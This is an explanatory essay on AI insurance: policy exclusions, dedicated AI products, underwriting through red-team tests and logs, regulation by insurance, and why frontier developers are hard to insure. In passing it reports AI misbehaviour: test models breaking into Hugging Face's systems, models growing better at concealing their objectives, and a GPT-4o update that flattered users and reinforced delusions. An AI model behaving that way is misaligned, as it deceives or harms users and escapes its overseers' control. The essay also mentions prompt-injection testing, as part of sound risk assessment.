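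Companies can try to settle what an exclusion covers before a claim arises. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises them to negotiate to remove phrases such as "arising out of" and to exempt incidental uses of AI. Those that can't will have to wait for the courts to decide. In July the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that there was no leading case yet and that she expected the first disputes to involve E&O and D&O policies.

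### Market correction or regulation by withdrawal

Trout and colleagues call the exclusions a "healthy market correction" because they remove risks that insurers had not priced. Lam writes that an underwriter who cannot exclude one uncertain risk may refuse the customer altogether. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want the lost cover back.

A company buying back excluded cover may have to show that it manages AI carefully. Kalinich (2025), an Aon executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that new AI additions to policies typically tied the price to documented controls, such as audit trails and validation, and that underwriters were more willing to offer broad terms where those controls were strong.

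An exclusion can also encourage care in a company that doesn't buy replacement cover. Suppose the shop's chatbot causes $40,000 of losses in an average year, and having staff check its safety advice would cost $15,000 and halve the losses. If insurance covers the losses at a fixed premium, the shop pays for the checks but the insurer keeps the $20,000 saving. Without cover, the shop keeps the saving and is $5,000 better off after paying for the checks.

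This works only if the shop knows about the exclusion, and many companies apparently don't know about theirs. Lucas writes that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

Allen, by contrast, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal". He writes that insurers used to improve safety by attaching conditions to cover, as they did with fire codes. A blanket exclusion sets no condition that a careful company could meet. Larkfield, with its $50 cap on refunds, would lose the same cover as a competitor with no cap. Many customers refuse to deal with suppliers that lack insurance, so Allen considers an uninsurable activity "effectively prohibited"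 for most businesses.

He argues that insurers withdrew mainly because they cannot see how their customers use AI and so cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. He wants state regulators to agree on how broad exclusions should be before the forms for AI agents arrive. He would require insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether it covers AI, excludes it or remains silent. He also recommends licensing independent verification organisations, an idea developed by Fathom, which funded the paper.

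Allen is right that the exclusions set no safety standard, but his evidence that insurers have withdrawn is weaker. He accepts that existing policies generally cover AI and that many insurers have so far only secured the option to exclude it. He also relies on a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, which Allen calls "the visualization of the retreat". But different policies have always covered different losses. If exactly one type of policy covered each risk, 98 combinations would be marked as excluded even though a company could insure every risk. The table also dates from October 2025, before the Verisk forms took effect.

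Abraham and Sharkey expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because they think a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. Specialist insurers already sell some AI cover, but Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer using regulated forms, replaced the cover that the exclusions removed. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini (2026) reported in October in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

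Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion, for losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Such a failure would affect many policyholders, none of whom could prevent it. To apply the exclusion, Larkfield's insurer would need to know whether the model or Larkfield's own settings had caused a loss, and it is often impossible to tell without detailed logs. The exclusion would therefore give Larkfield a reason to keep better records. It would also leave the insurer with little financial interest in how the frontier developer tests its models.

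## Dedicated AI insurance and what underwriters ask for

A company whose policy excludes AI losses, or is unclear because it doesn't mention them, can buy affirmative cover, which expressly promises to pay for stated AI losses. Some insurers add this cover to policies their customers already hold. CFC, for example, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. Other insurers sell separate AI policies, which differ most in what has to go wrong before the insurer pays.

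### What makes each policy pay

The oldest product is aiSure, from Munich Re, a large German insurer. The company's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates its first AI policy, for a fraud-detection model, to 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on how well a model should perform, and the policy pays if the model does worse.

Suppose Larkfield guarantees a retailer that its agent will decide at least 97% of refund requests correctly, and promises $40 for each additional error if it falls short. If accuracy falls to 95% over 100,000 requests, Larkfield owes the retailer $80,000 and the insurer pays. The retailer doesn't have to sue or prove that Larkfield was careless. But if accuracy stays at 98% and one wrong answer leads to a $300,000 lawsuit, the insurer pays nothing under the performance guarantee. Munich Re sells other versions that cover lawsuits and a company's own losses.

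Performance cover needs a reliable record of which decisions were right. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* quotes examples from Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that sells this cover with Munich Re. They include a model that values homes to within 10% of the final sale price and a tool that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. The sale price shows whether a valuation was good, but it is harder to agree on whether a long conversation with a customer went well.

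Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, which means insurers in the Lloyd's market authorise it to issue policies for them. Its policy pays when somebody outside the insured company makes a claim. Armilla (2026) lists the policy as covering financial losses from false answers, defamation, leaked data, wrong actions by AI agents and damage to other people's property. The policy also covers legal costs and some fines under AI laws, though one of the two laws Armilla names is Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect.

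Testudo also covers claims by outsiders, including claims for the injuries and property damage that the Verisk forms exclude, so its policy would suit the hardware shop with the dangerous cleaning advice. The policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims that arrive during the policy period rather than injuries that happen during it.

Larkfield might struggle to buy dedicated AI insurance. Before its launch, Testudo told Big "I" that it would not yet insure companies that sell AI products as a service, because technology E&O policies covered them. CSIS reports that the AI cover AXA XL adds to its cyber policies is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not users of outside services. Larkfield rents a model and sells a service built on it, so it could be ineligible for both.

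AIUC offers insurance for agents that hold its AIUC-1 certificate. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC works with large insurance companies to provide it. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives the example of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data.

The sellers and their partners publish coverage limits more readily than exclusions. The table's details on Testudo's backing come from Atrium, one of its insurers, while Armilla names its own insurers. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes what Mosaic excludes, and Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's limit.

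| Product | Highest published limit | Insurers behind it | Known restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic with aiSure | €15 million | Mosaic, with Munich Re's expertise | Leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies |
| Armilla | $25 million | Chaucer, Axis Capital, Convex and others | Its announcement lists none |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Atrium, QBE and Apollo | No sellers of AI services, under its 2025 plans |
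| AIUC | $50 million | Unnamed | Its announcements list none |

Trout and colleagues call the products on the market expensive and often narrow. They estimate that the largest deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

A policy's breadth is also hard to judge from its advertising. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. By their count, AIUC claims to cover 44 of the threats, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and aiSure 12. But they counted a broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" as cover for every threat it could plausibly include, and they warn that the signed contracts would support far fewer. A buyer might be safer with aiSure, whose contract states a measurable trigger, than with a product that claims to cover more threats but lists its exclusions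 only in the policy.

### From a yearly form to the agent's logs

An underwriter usually begins with a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an AI agent deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends, and how closely people check its work. They also suggest asking who is in charge of AI risk and whether that person understands it.

One way to find out is to ask about the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. Larkfield's agent breaks the rule because it reads receipts from strangers, sees customers' accounts and pays out money. An underwriter might still accept it because of the $50 refund cap, or might insist that staff approve every payment. Leung and colleagues examined a very similar combination and found no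 insurance product that appeared to price it directly.

Questionnaires remain common because they cost little to run, although applicants misunderstand questions or slant their answers, and the answers go out of date. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* calls AI underwriting "largely questionnaire-driven and subjective", though Kovrr sells an alternative. CSIS reports that Beazley, a large cyber insurer, asks about AI governance as a condition of cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes policy additions that require customers to disclose how they use AI.

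Testudo asks for even less. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's model provider, the application and the wider business. Testudo studies American lawsuits to learn which uses of AI attract claims, so its price may accurately reflect the risks of a type of customer, but an hour is not enough to find out whether a particular customer's chatbot works well.

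Munich Re and Armilla look more closely at the AI system. Munich Re examines how the developer built, updates and monitors the model, then uses the model's past results to estimate how often it will underperform. Armilla includes an independent certification of the system with each policy.

Trout and colleagues recommend several kinds of test to insurers. A benchmark gives different models the same questions so they can be roughly compared. A performance evaluation measures one agent's failures in ordinary work, and red-teaming tests the agent under attack. For systems with several agents, "chaos testing" deliberately breaks one part to see whether the failure spreads. Larkfield could feed its refund agent a false account balance from another program and check whether the agent halts or starts paying out.

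Underwriters may also ask for logs of incidents, near misses and times staff overruled the agent. Insurers can use these records again when assessing a claim. If Larkfield promised that staff would review every large refund and the log shows that the reviews stopped in March, the insurer has grounds to dispute the claim. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers will eventually send insurers some of this information directly, including which model version a customer runs and whether it has switched off the content filters. They compare this to the devices that car insurers use to track driving.

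### How test results led to the ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes AI voices and a platform on which other companies build voice agents. On 11 February 2026, it announced the first insurance policy for voice agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, calls it the first insurance policy for any AI agent. That claim is doubtful because Armilla had announced cover for agent failures three weeks earlier.

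ElevenLabs reports that before its agents were insured, they went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on real AI failures such as false answers and prompt injection. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC's score for the agent then feeds into the policy. The customer names the three to five risks that worry it most. ElevenLabs's policy covers financial losses from false answers, leaked data and unauthorised advice, and established insurers carry the losses.

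So ElevenLabs needed the certificate to get this cover. The announcement does not include the pass rate, premium, limit, exclusions or insurer, so outsiders cannot tell how the certificate affected the terms, or whether a slightly worse score would have raised the price.

Nearly 6,000 tests can be too few to detect costly errors, which can be very rare. Suppose an agent makes 2 costly errors in every 100,000 conversations. A tester would expect to see about 0.12 errors in 5,835 ordinary conversations, so the most likely result is none. An agent with twice that error rate would probably also show none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 100,000, the tester would need about 150,000 conversations without a costly error.

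AIUC's tests are attacks, which expose weaknesses much faster than ordinary conversations do. To set a price from the results, an underwriter must also estimate how often real callers will attack the agent, which the tests cannot measure. A year of carefully checked logs would help with that estimate, but might no longer do so after the company changes the model.

ElevenLabs says customers who build on its platform start "up to 75%" of the way to certification. They still have to do the rest, which took one customer with an agent for property inquiries four weeks. A retailer that gives its own agent new instructions and tools should not assume that ElevenLabs' certificate or policy covers it.

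### Pricing one agent

Suppose Larkfield's agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a year and makes 2 costly errors per 100,000, at $15,000 each. The insurer expects 20 errors and $300,000 in losses. If Larkfield halves the error rate, the expected loss falls by $150,000.

The premium has to be higher than the expected loss. Trout and colleagues offer a simple formula:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

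Severity is the cost of an error, probability is the error rate, and exposure is the number of conversations. The adjustments reflect the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once. With no adjustments and a 20% margin, Larkfield would pay $375,000, or $187,500 if it halved its error rate. Spending $100,000 a year to halve the rate would therefore be worthwhile, provided the insurer believed the new rate.

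Insurers have few AI claims from which to estimate severity, but they can often use figures from claims over human mistakes. For example, a chatbot that defames someone creates much the same legal claim as an employee who does so. Red-teaming helps estimate the worst case, which for Larkfield depends partly on its $50 refund cap.

Insurers commonly use a company's revenue to estimate its exposure, but this estimate can be badly wrong. Another company with Larkfield's revenue and error rate might use its agent for only 10,000 conversations a year. Its expected loss would be $3,000, a hundredth of Larkfield's, but under revenue-based pricing it would pay the same premium and so subsidise Larkfield.

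### One fault and a thousand claims

So far the calculation treats Larkfield's errors as unrelated to anyone else's. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance that a fault in one widely used model costs each of the insurer's 1,000 policyholders $2 million. This adds only $20,000 to the expected loss on each policy, but it exposes the insurer to a single $2 billion loss.

If each policyholder instead had a separate 1% chance of losing $2 million, the insurer would expect about ten claims a year, or $20 million, and would almost never face more than $40 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, but only the shared fault could ruin the insurer. Even if every customer paid $395,000 a year, one shared fault would use up about five years of premiums.

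Charging each customer another $20,000 does not solve this, because the insurer needs the $2 billion in the year of the fault. The insurer can buy insurance of its own, exclude failures of the underlying model, or lower its limits. With a limit of $500,000 per customer for such faults, the worst case falls to $500 million. Trout and colleagues think this kind of risk is still low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly as businesses rely more on the same few models. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly covers losses accumulating across many insured companies. A policy might still pay its own holder after a shared fault, depending on the wording.

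### Whether good results bring cheaper cover

Kvist compares the AIUC-1 certificate to airbags, which can earn a driver a better rate. At AIUC's launch, according to Goldman, he suggested only that certified agents "could" get better terms. Munich Re says a model's quality and stability determine the premium, but it publishes no rates. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) promotes "standards-based underwriting", which suggests that Armilla considers ISO certificates in its underwriting decisions. Kovrr advertises discounts of up to 20% for companies that use its monitoring, but an advertised maximum is poor evidence of what customers save.

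In other kinds of insurance, Trout and colleagues cite premium reductions of up to 25% for cyber customers with excellent security, and differences of up to about 40% between nuclear plants based on engineers' safety reports. They recommend that AI insurers adjust premiums in the same way. No insurer seems to have published a comparison of what similar companies pay for AI cover with and without a certificate, so the size of any discount for certification is unknown.

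There is better evidence that tests and records determine who gets cover. AIUC's policies require its certificate, and Mosaic needs past predictions and outcomes before it will insure a guarantee. These requirements put less pressure on a customer who can go to another insurer. A retailer that does not want adversarial testing of its chatbot can ask Testudo for a quote, if it will accept a lower coverage limit.

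### Demand without sales figures

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US who were involved in buying insurance for companies that use generative AI. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that more than 90% saw a need for AI cover and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Respondents worried most about cyberattacks, followed by claims from customers and partners.

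These answers measure intentions, and saying yes to a survey does not commit a company to paying. An extra 10% may also buy little cover. A company that spends $500,000 a year on insurance would be offering another $50,000, which is a sixth of the expected loss from Larkfield's agent. Some respondents, though, may have been willing to pay much more than 10%.

The survey also found that companies which use AI heavily, or have already had serious failures, were more interested in AI insurance than others. This points to adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. Suppose half of the applicants expect $300,000 in losses and half expect $150,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It must charge each applicant $225,000 just to cover claims. If the safer half leave because that is too expensive, the insurer loses an average of $75,000 on each remaining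 customer. Tests and logs help the insurer identify the safer companies and offer them a price they might accept.

Sales would be a better guide to demand, but there are no public totals for AI policies or premiums. The announcements from Armilla, Testudo's insurers, Mosaic and AIUC give limits but not the number of customers. Trout and colleagues want American regulators to make insurers report AI policies, premiums and claims separately, as insurers already do for cyber insurance. In July 2025 Kvist predicted a $500 billion market by 2030. Seven months later he expected AIUC to lose money at first while it gathered data, according to TBPN Digest. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that performance cover already has a history of claims, but he did not say how many or what they cost.

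## Whether insurance makes the insured safer

If an insurer charges Larkfield less when its agent makes fewer errors, Larkfield has a reason to reduce those errors. Some scholars think insurers could give frontier developers a similar incentive, and so take on part of a regulator's job. They call this regulation by insurance.

### The argument and its starting point

Insurers bear the losses, can measure risk from many companies' claims, and can make cover or its price depend on precautions. The argument is that they therefore prevent more harm than insurance encourages.

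The last claim is the disputed one, because insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people have less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. The hardware shop with full cover at a fixed premium, for example, had no financial reason to spend $15,000 checking its chatbot's safety advice.

In 2012, the law scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for regulation by insurance, comparing insurers to regulators that set standards of conduct and monitor behaviour. Ten years later, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out its limits, pointing to insurers that had underpriced risks to win customers or had helped customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may also lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement.

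*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews this debate and proposes a model to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries but not others. Trout works for AIUC but writes that it did not fund the research.

Suppose the shop's insurer takes $20,000 off the premium if staff check the safety advice. The checks are worth paying for again, but the shop is now only as careful as it would have been without insurance. Insurance can make the shop more careful than that only if its incentives were faulty before it bought the policy. Trout calls these faults distortions. In his model, the size of the distortions limits how much good insurance can do, and the insurer's efforts, minus moral hazard, determine how much of that good it achieves.

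### A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes

The best-known distortion affects companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they might cause.

Suppose a frontier developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. On average it would prevent $250 million of harm a year (0.05% of $500 billion), so society would gain from it. But the developer can lose at most its $50 billion, so the precaution would save the developer an average of only $25 million a year. The developer is financially better off skipping it.

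Suppose the developer has insurance that pays once its own assets have run out. The insurer charges the expected loss and lowers the premium if the developer takes the precaution. The precaution then saves the developer 0.05% of the combined amount that it and the insurer can pay. That saving reaches $100 million only if the combined amount is $200 billion, which would require $150 billion of cover. With $20 billion of cover, which Trout considers the most that commercial insurers could offer one company, the precaution would save the developer $35 million.

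The law would have to require the developer to buy this policy, because the developer gains nothing by insuring losses it would never have to pay. The insurer would also have to notice the precaution and lower the premium for it. If it based the premium on revenue instead, the saving would fall back to $25 million.

Whether the insurer or the developer pays first also affects safety. If a policy covered a $20 billion accident from the first dollar, the developer would keep all its assets and have less reason to prevent such accidents. According to Trout, Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston Law Center would therefore have the insurer pay only after the developer's own assets are exhausted.

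Research on environmental damage offers some evidence for this theory. Trout cites studies showing that companies take less care when they have too few assets to pay for the pollution they cause. Trout also cites a 2019 study of drilling in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

### Distortions at the frontier

Trout nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion among the largest AI developers. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion claim would not have bankrupted them, although it might have bankrupted several start-ups. He also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

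But $20 billion is Trout's estimate of what insurers could cover, and the harm could be far larger. The developer in the example could easily pay a $20 billion claim, and it still skips the precaution. Trout's test shows that insurers can't do much about judgment-proofness at the largest companies, but it doesn't show that the problem is small.

He gives more weight to four other distortions:

- Developers are racing for market share, and work on rare disasters does little to help them win.
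- A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors can use the results.
- One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did, so each company bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness.
- Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect unlikely events.

An insurer could help with all four. It has no stake in which developer wins the race, and if it covers several, it benefits when they all adopt the same safety improvement. Financial regulators also make insurers plan for rare losses. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

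Trout sees much less scope for insurance to reduce ordinary failures, because developers already lose customers over them. A developer whose chatbot invents fewer facts will sell more, with or without an insurer. If he is right, the AI policies now on sale concentrate on the losses where insurance adds least to safety and leave out most of the catastrophes where it might add more.

### Fires, cars and factories

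Underwriters Laboratories fits the argument well, because the insurers that founded it paid for electrical fires, and its tests could catch faulty equipment before anyone installed it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains that insurers can also capture benefits of fire prevention that individual owners miss. An owner who makes a house fire-resistant isn't paid for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, makes a similar argument from the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Dattani sits on the board of METR, the non-profit evaluator.

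American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout writes that such work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, medical care and traffic laws must have contributed too, and he does not estimate the insurers' share.

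Studies of individual drivers are more informative, but their results are mixed. One found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and became 30% safer. A study of traffic deaths found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

Factories are a third example. In the 1910s, new laws made American employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits better technology as well as better safety practices for the decline.

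Insurers could learn from claims for fires, crashes and factory injuries because these happen often, but they might have no earlier cases to learn from before an AI catastrophe. Trout responds with the example of nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. But estimating a risk well is easier than reducing it, and the operators of American nuclear plants already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout concedes that sceptics "have a point" here, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the insurers.

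### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI and the most discouraging. Schwarcz, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, studied it in a 2025 paper and summarised their findings in two articles.

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims began to sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. A 2015 study put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, more than the cost of detecting and investigating it. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand the market for this insurance. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, officials hoped insurers would learn from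 claims which defences worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their advice every year, much faster than any regulator could.

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to make computer systems more secure. They give several reasons.

Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's claims did not predict the next year's well. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

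Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) while some old accounts still lacked it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep these assessments light. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

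Even the insurers' claims files did not always show which defences had failed. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes kept that information out of the records, because the victims' lawyers might obtain it and use it in court. This protected the customer from damages but made later attacks harder to prevent.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, so the incident would not appear in any record of AI losses. There is also less agreement about which AI safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for risks that leave plenty of evidence, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and accept that narrow performance guarantees can work.

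They conclude that governments should require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests, without waiting for insurers. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. For the same reason, they approve of California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which relies on disclosure. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

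### Has cyber insurance improved?

Others read the same history more favourably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication routine. An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, describes cyber insurance as a central reason for better security at "countless enterprises", but offers no figures.

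In a more specific reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout writes that insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud companies, instead of relying only on a yearly form. They have also agreed on some defences every customer should have. He adds that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor, since an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. These are improvements in how insurers measure risk, but Trout does not show that customers suffer fewer attacks as a result.

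Trout also points out that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of NotPetya. He blames the heavier losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which few people had foreseen. These figures show that insurers charged enough, but not that anyone became safer, because the percentage would stay the same if attacks and premiums both doubled. Schwarcz and Wolff already accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent, and Trout acknowledges that good overall results are little evidence of whether each customer pays the right price.

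His stronger argument is that even crude prices discourage excessive activity. If Larkfield's agent handles twice as many conversations and the premium doubles, Larkfield has to consider whether the extra business is worth the extra risk. This works less well for a frontier developer whose premium depends on sales, because a model can cause harm before it is sold. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing.

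Both sides agree that insurance needs help from the law to work well. Trout describes the same problem with lawyers, who sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, he wants the law to require more disclosure.

### A compulsory policy and a mutual insurer

In his 2025 paper, Trout also identifies when insurers work hardest to prevent losses. People in the industry told him that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. An insurer exposed to a catastrophe cannot wait to learn about the risk from claims, so it has to study the causes in advance. Specialist insurers know their customers' technology better than general insurers do. An insurer with no competitors keeps the benefit of its own safety research.

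Research on pollution insurance broadly supports him. Insurance sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent releases, but it appears to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

A law that made every company using AI buy $100 million of general cover would meet few of these conditions. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of customers and exclude the worst risks. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurance companies they own). Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each for a short list of catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure failure, and captives would not satisfy the requirement.

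Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If AI developers owned one together, they would share the savings from fewer accidents, and their engineers could help inspect one another's work. American nuclear operators created a mutual that insures only members of the industry's own safety institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. If AI developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to make ordinary insurers cover them jointly, at a higher price.

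Trout argues that no single developer could control the mutual's board. But if all the members wanted to release models quickly, they could still agree on lenient rules. He would limit this danger by requiring the insurer to hold a high financial rating, which would make it harder to set premiums too low. That helps only if the rating agency understands the risk. The nuclear mutual also works alongside a federal regulator that can take away an operator's licence, whereas frontier developers face no such regulator.

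A mutual would also struggle with deliberate misuse. Trout warns that insurers face extra difficulties when losses come from crime, yet his list of catastrophes includes attacks a criminal might carry out with a developer's model. The mutual could require better safeguards against misuse, but attackers would adapt, as they did in cyber insurance.

### Who has to be liable

All these proposals depend on someone being liable for the harm. In comments to a California working group, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. A developer that owes its victims nothing has no reason to buy liability insurance, and any insurer it had would have no claims to prevent.

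The liability rule also affects what the insurer does. Under negligence, a developer's insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers or by keeping the industry's standard of reasonable care low. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so preventing accidents becomes the surer way to save money. Trout therefore favours strict liability for AI catastrophes. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for some AI harms, together with compulsory insurance for certain uses. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury, and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

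Anat Lior is another law scholar who has written in favour of using insurance to govern AI. According to Trout, Lior argues that insurance can also encourage innovation and competition, because small companies find it hard to spread large risks by themselves.

Weil is also a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, as are employees of the insurers Generali and QBE, though the paper states that each listed author does not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Weil's own proposals rely less on insurers than Trout's do. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he argues that once a possible disaster would exhaust a company's assets and any plausible insurance policy, the prospect of even greater harm gives the company no further reason to take care. For risks of that size, he would use punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation.

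Courts would charge the extra damages in smaller cases, while the company can still pay. Suppose that 10,000 minor accidents occur for every $500 billion disaster with the same cause. If courts added $50 million to the damages for each minor accident, the developer in the earlier example, with about ten such accidents a year, would pay an extra $500 million annually, equal to the average yearly harm from the disaster. If its $100 million precaution halved the minor accidents too, it would save $250 million a year and be worth buying even without insurance. But a court would have to estimate how many minor accidents occur for each disaster, and the method fails if no minor accidents precede the disaster.

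## Why frontier developers cannot be fully insured

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can provide the cover. Trout estimates that they could provide his proposed minimum of $2 billion for each frontier developer, but the $500 billion disaster in the earlier example is 250 times larger.

### The conditions for insuring a risk

Trout and colleagues treat insurability as a matter of degree. It depends partly on how much risk an insurer is willing to take and partly on more objective conditions. The insurer should be able to estimate the chance of a loss and should have many similar customers whose losses are independent of one another. Losses should be accidental, have a clear time, place, cause and cost, and be small enough for the insurer to absorb. Customers should also be able to afford the premium.

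Car insurance meets these conditions well. An insurer with a million drivers knows roughly how many will crash in a year. Few of them crash on purpose, one crash rarely causes another, and even a terrible crash costs a tiny fraction of the insurer's funds.

The chance of an ordinary AI failure is becoming easier to estimate. Analysts at AIUC compared an index of reported incidents with an index of use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

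Nobody can calculate a similar rate for catastrophes that have not happened. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation safety, but this would mainly help with failures that recur. AI also changes during the term of a policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a policy priced in January would cover agents that could complete tasks eight times as long by the following January.

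Developers themselves find the risk hard to measure. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". An insurer must also guess what a court would make the developer pay. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes this legal risk as possibly vast and unknown.

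### Three developers behind most deployments

Frontier developers fail the test of independence most clearly. Suppose an insurer covers three of them, each with a separate 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion claim. It expects an average of $600 million in claims a year, so a single claim would use up 33 years of premiums set at that level. A car insurer avoids this problem by spreading claims across a million customers, but there are too few frontier developers to do the same.

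A flaw in one developer's models could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Those businesses would claim on their own policies or seek compensation from the developer, and the same insurers might have to pay both kinds of claim.

A change to a model can reach its users quickly. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions.

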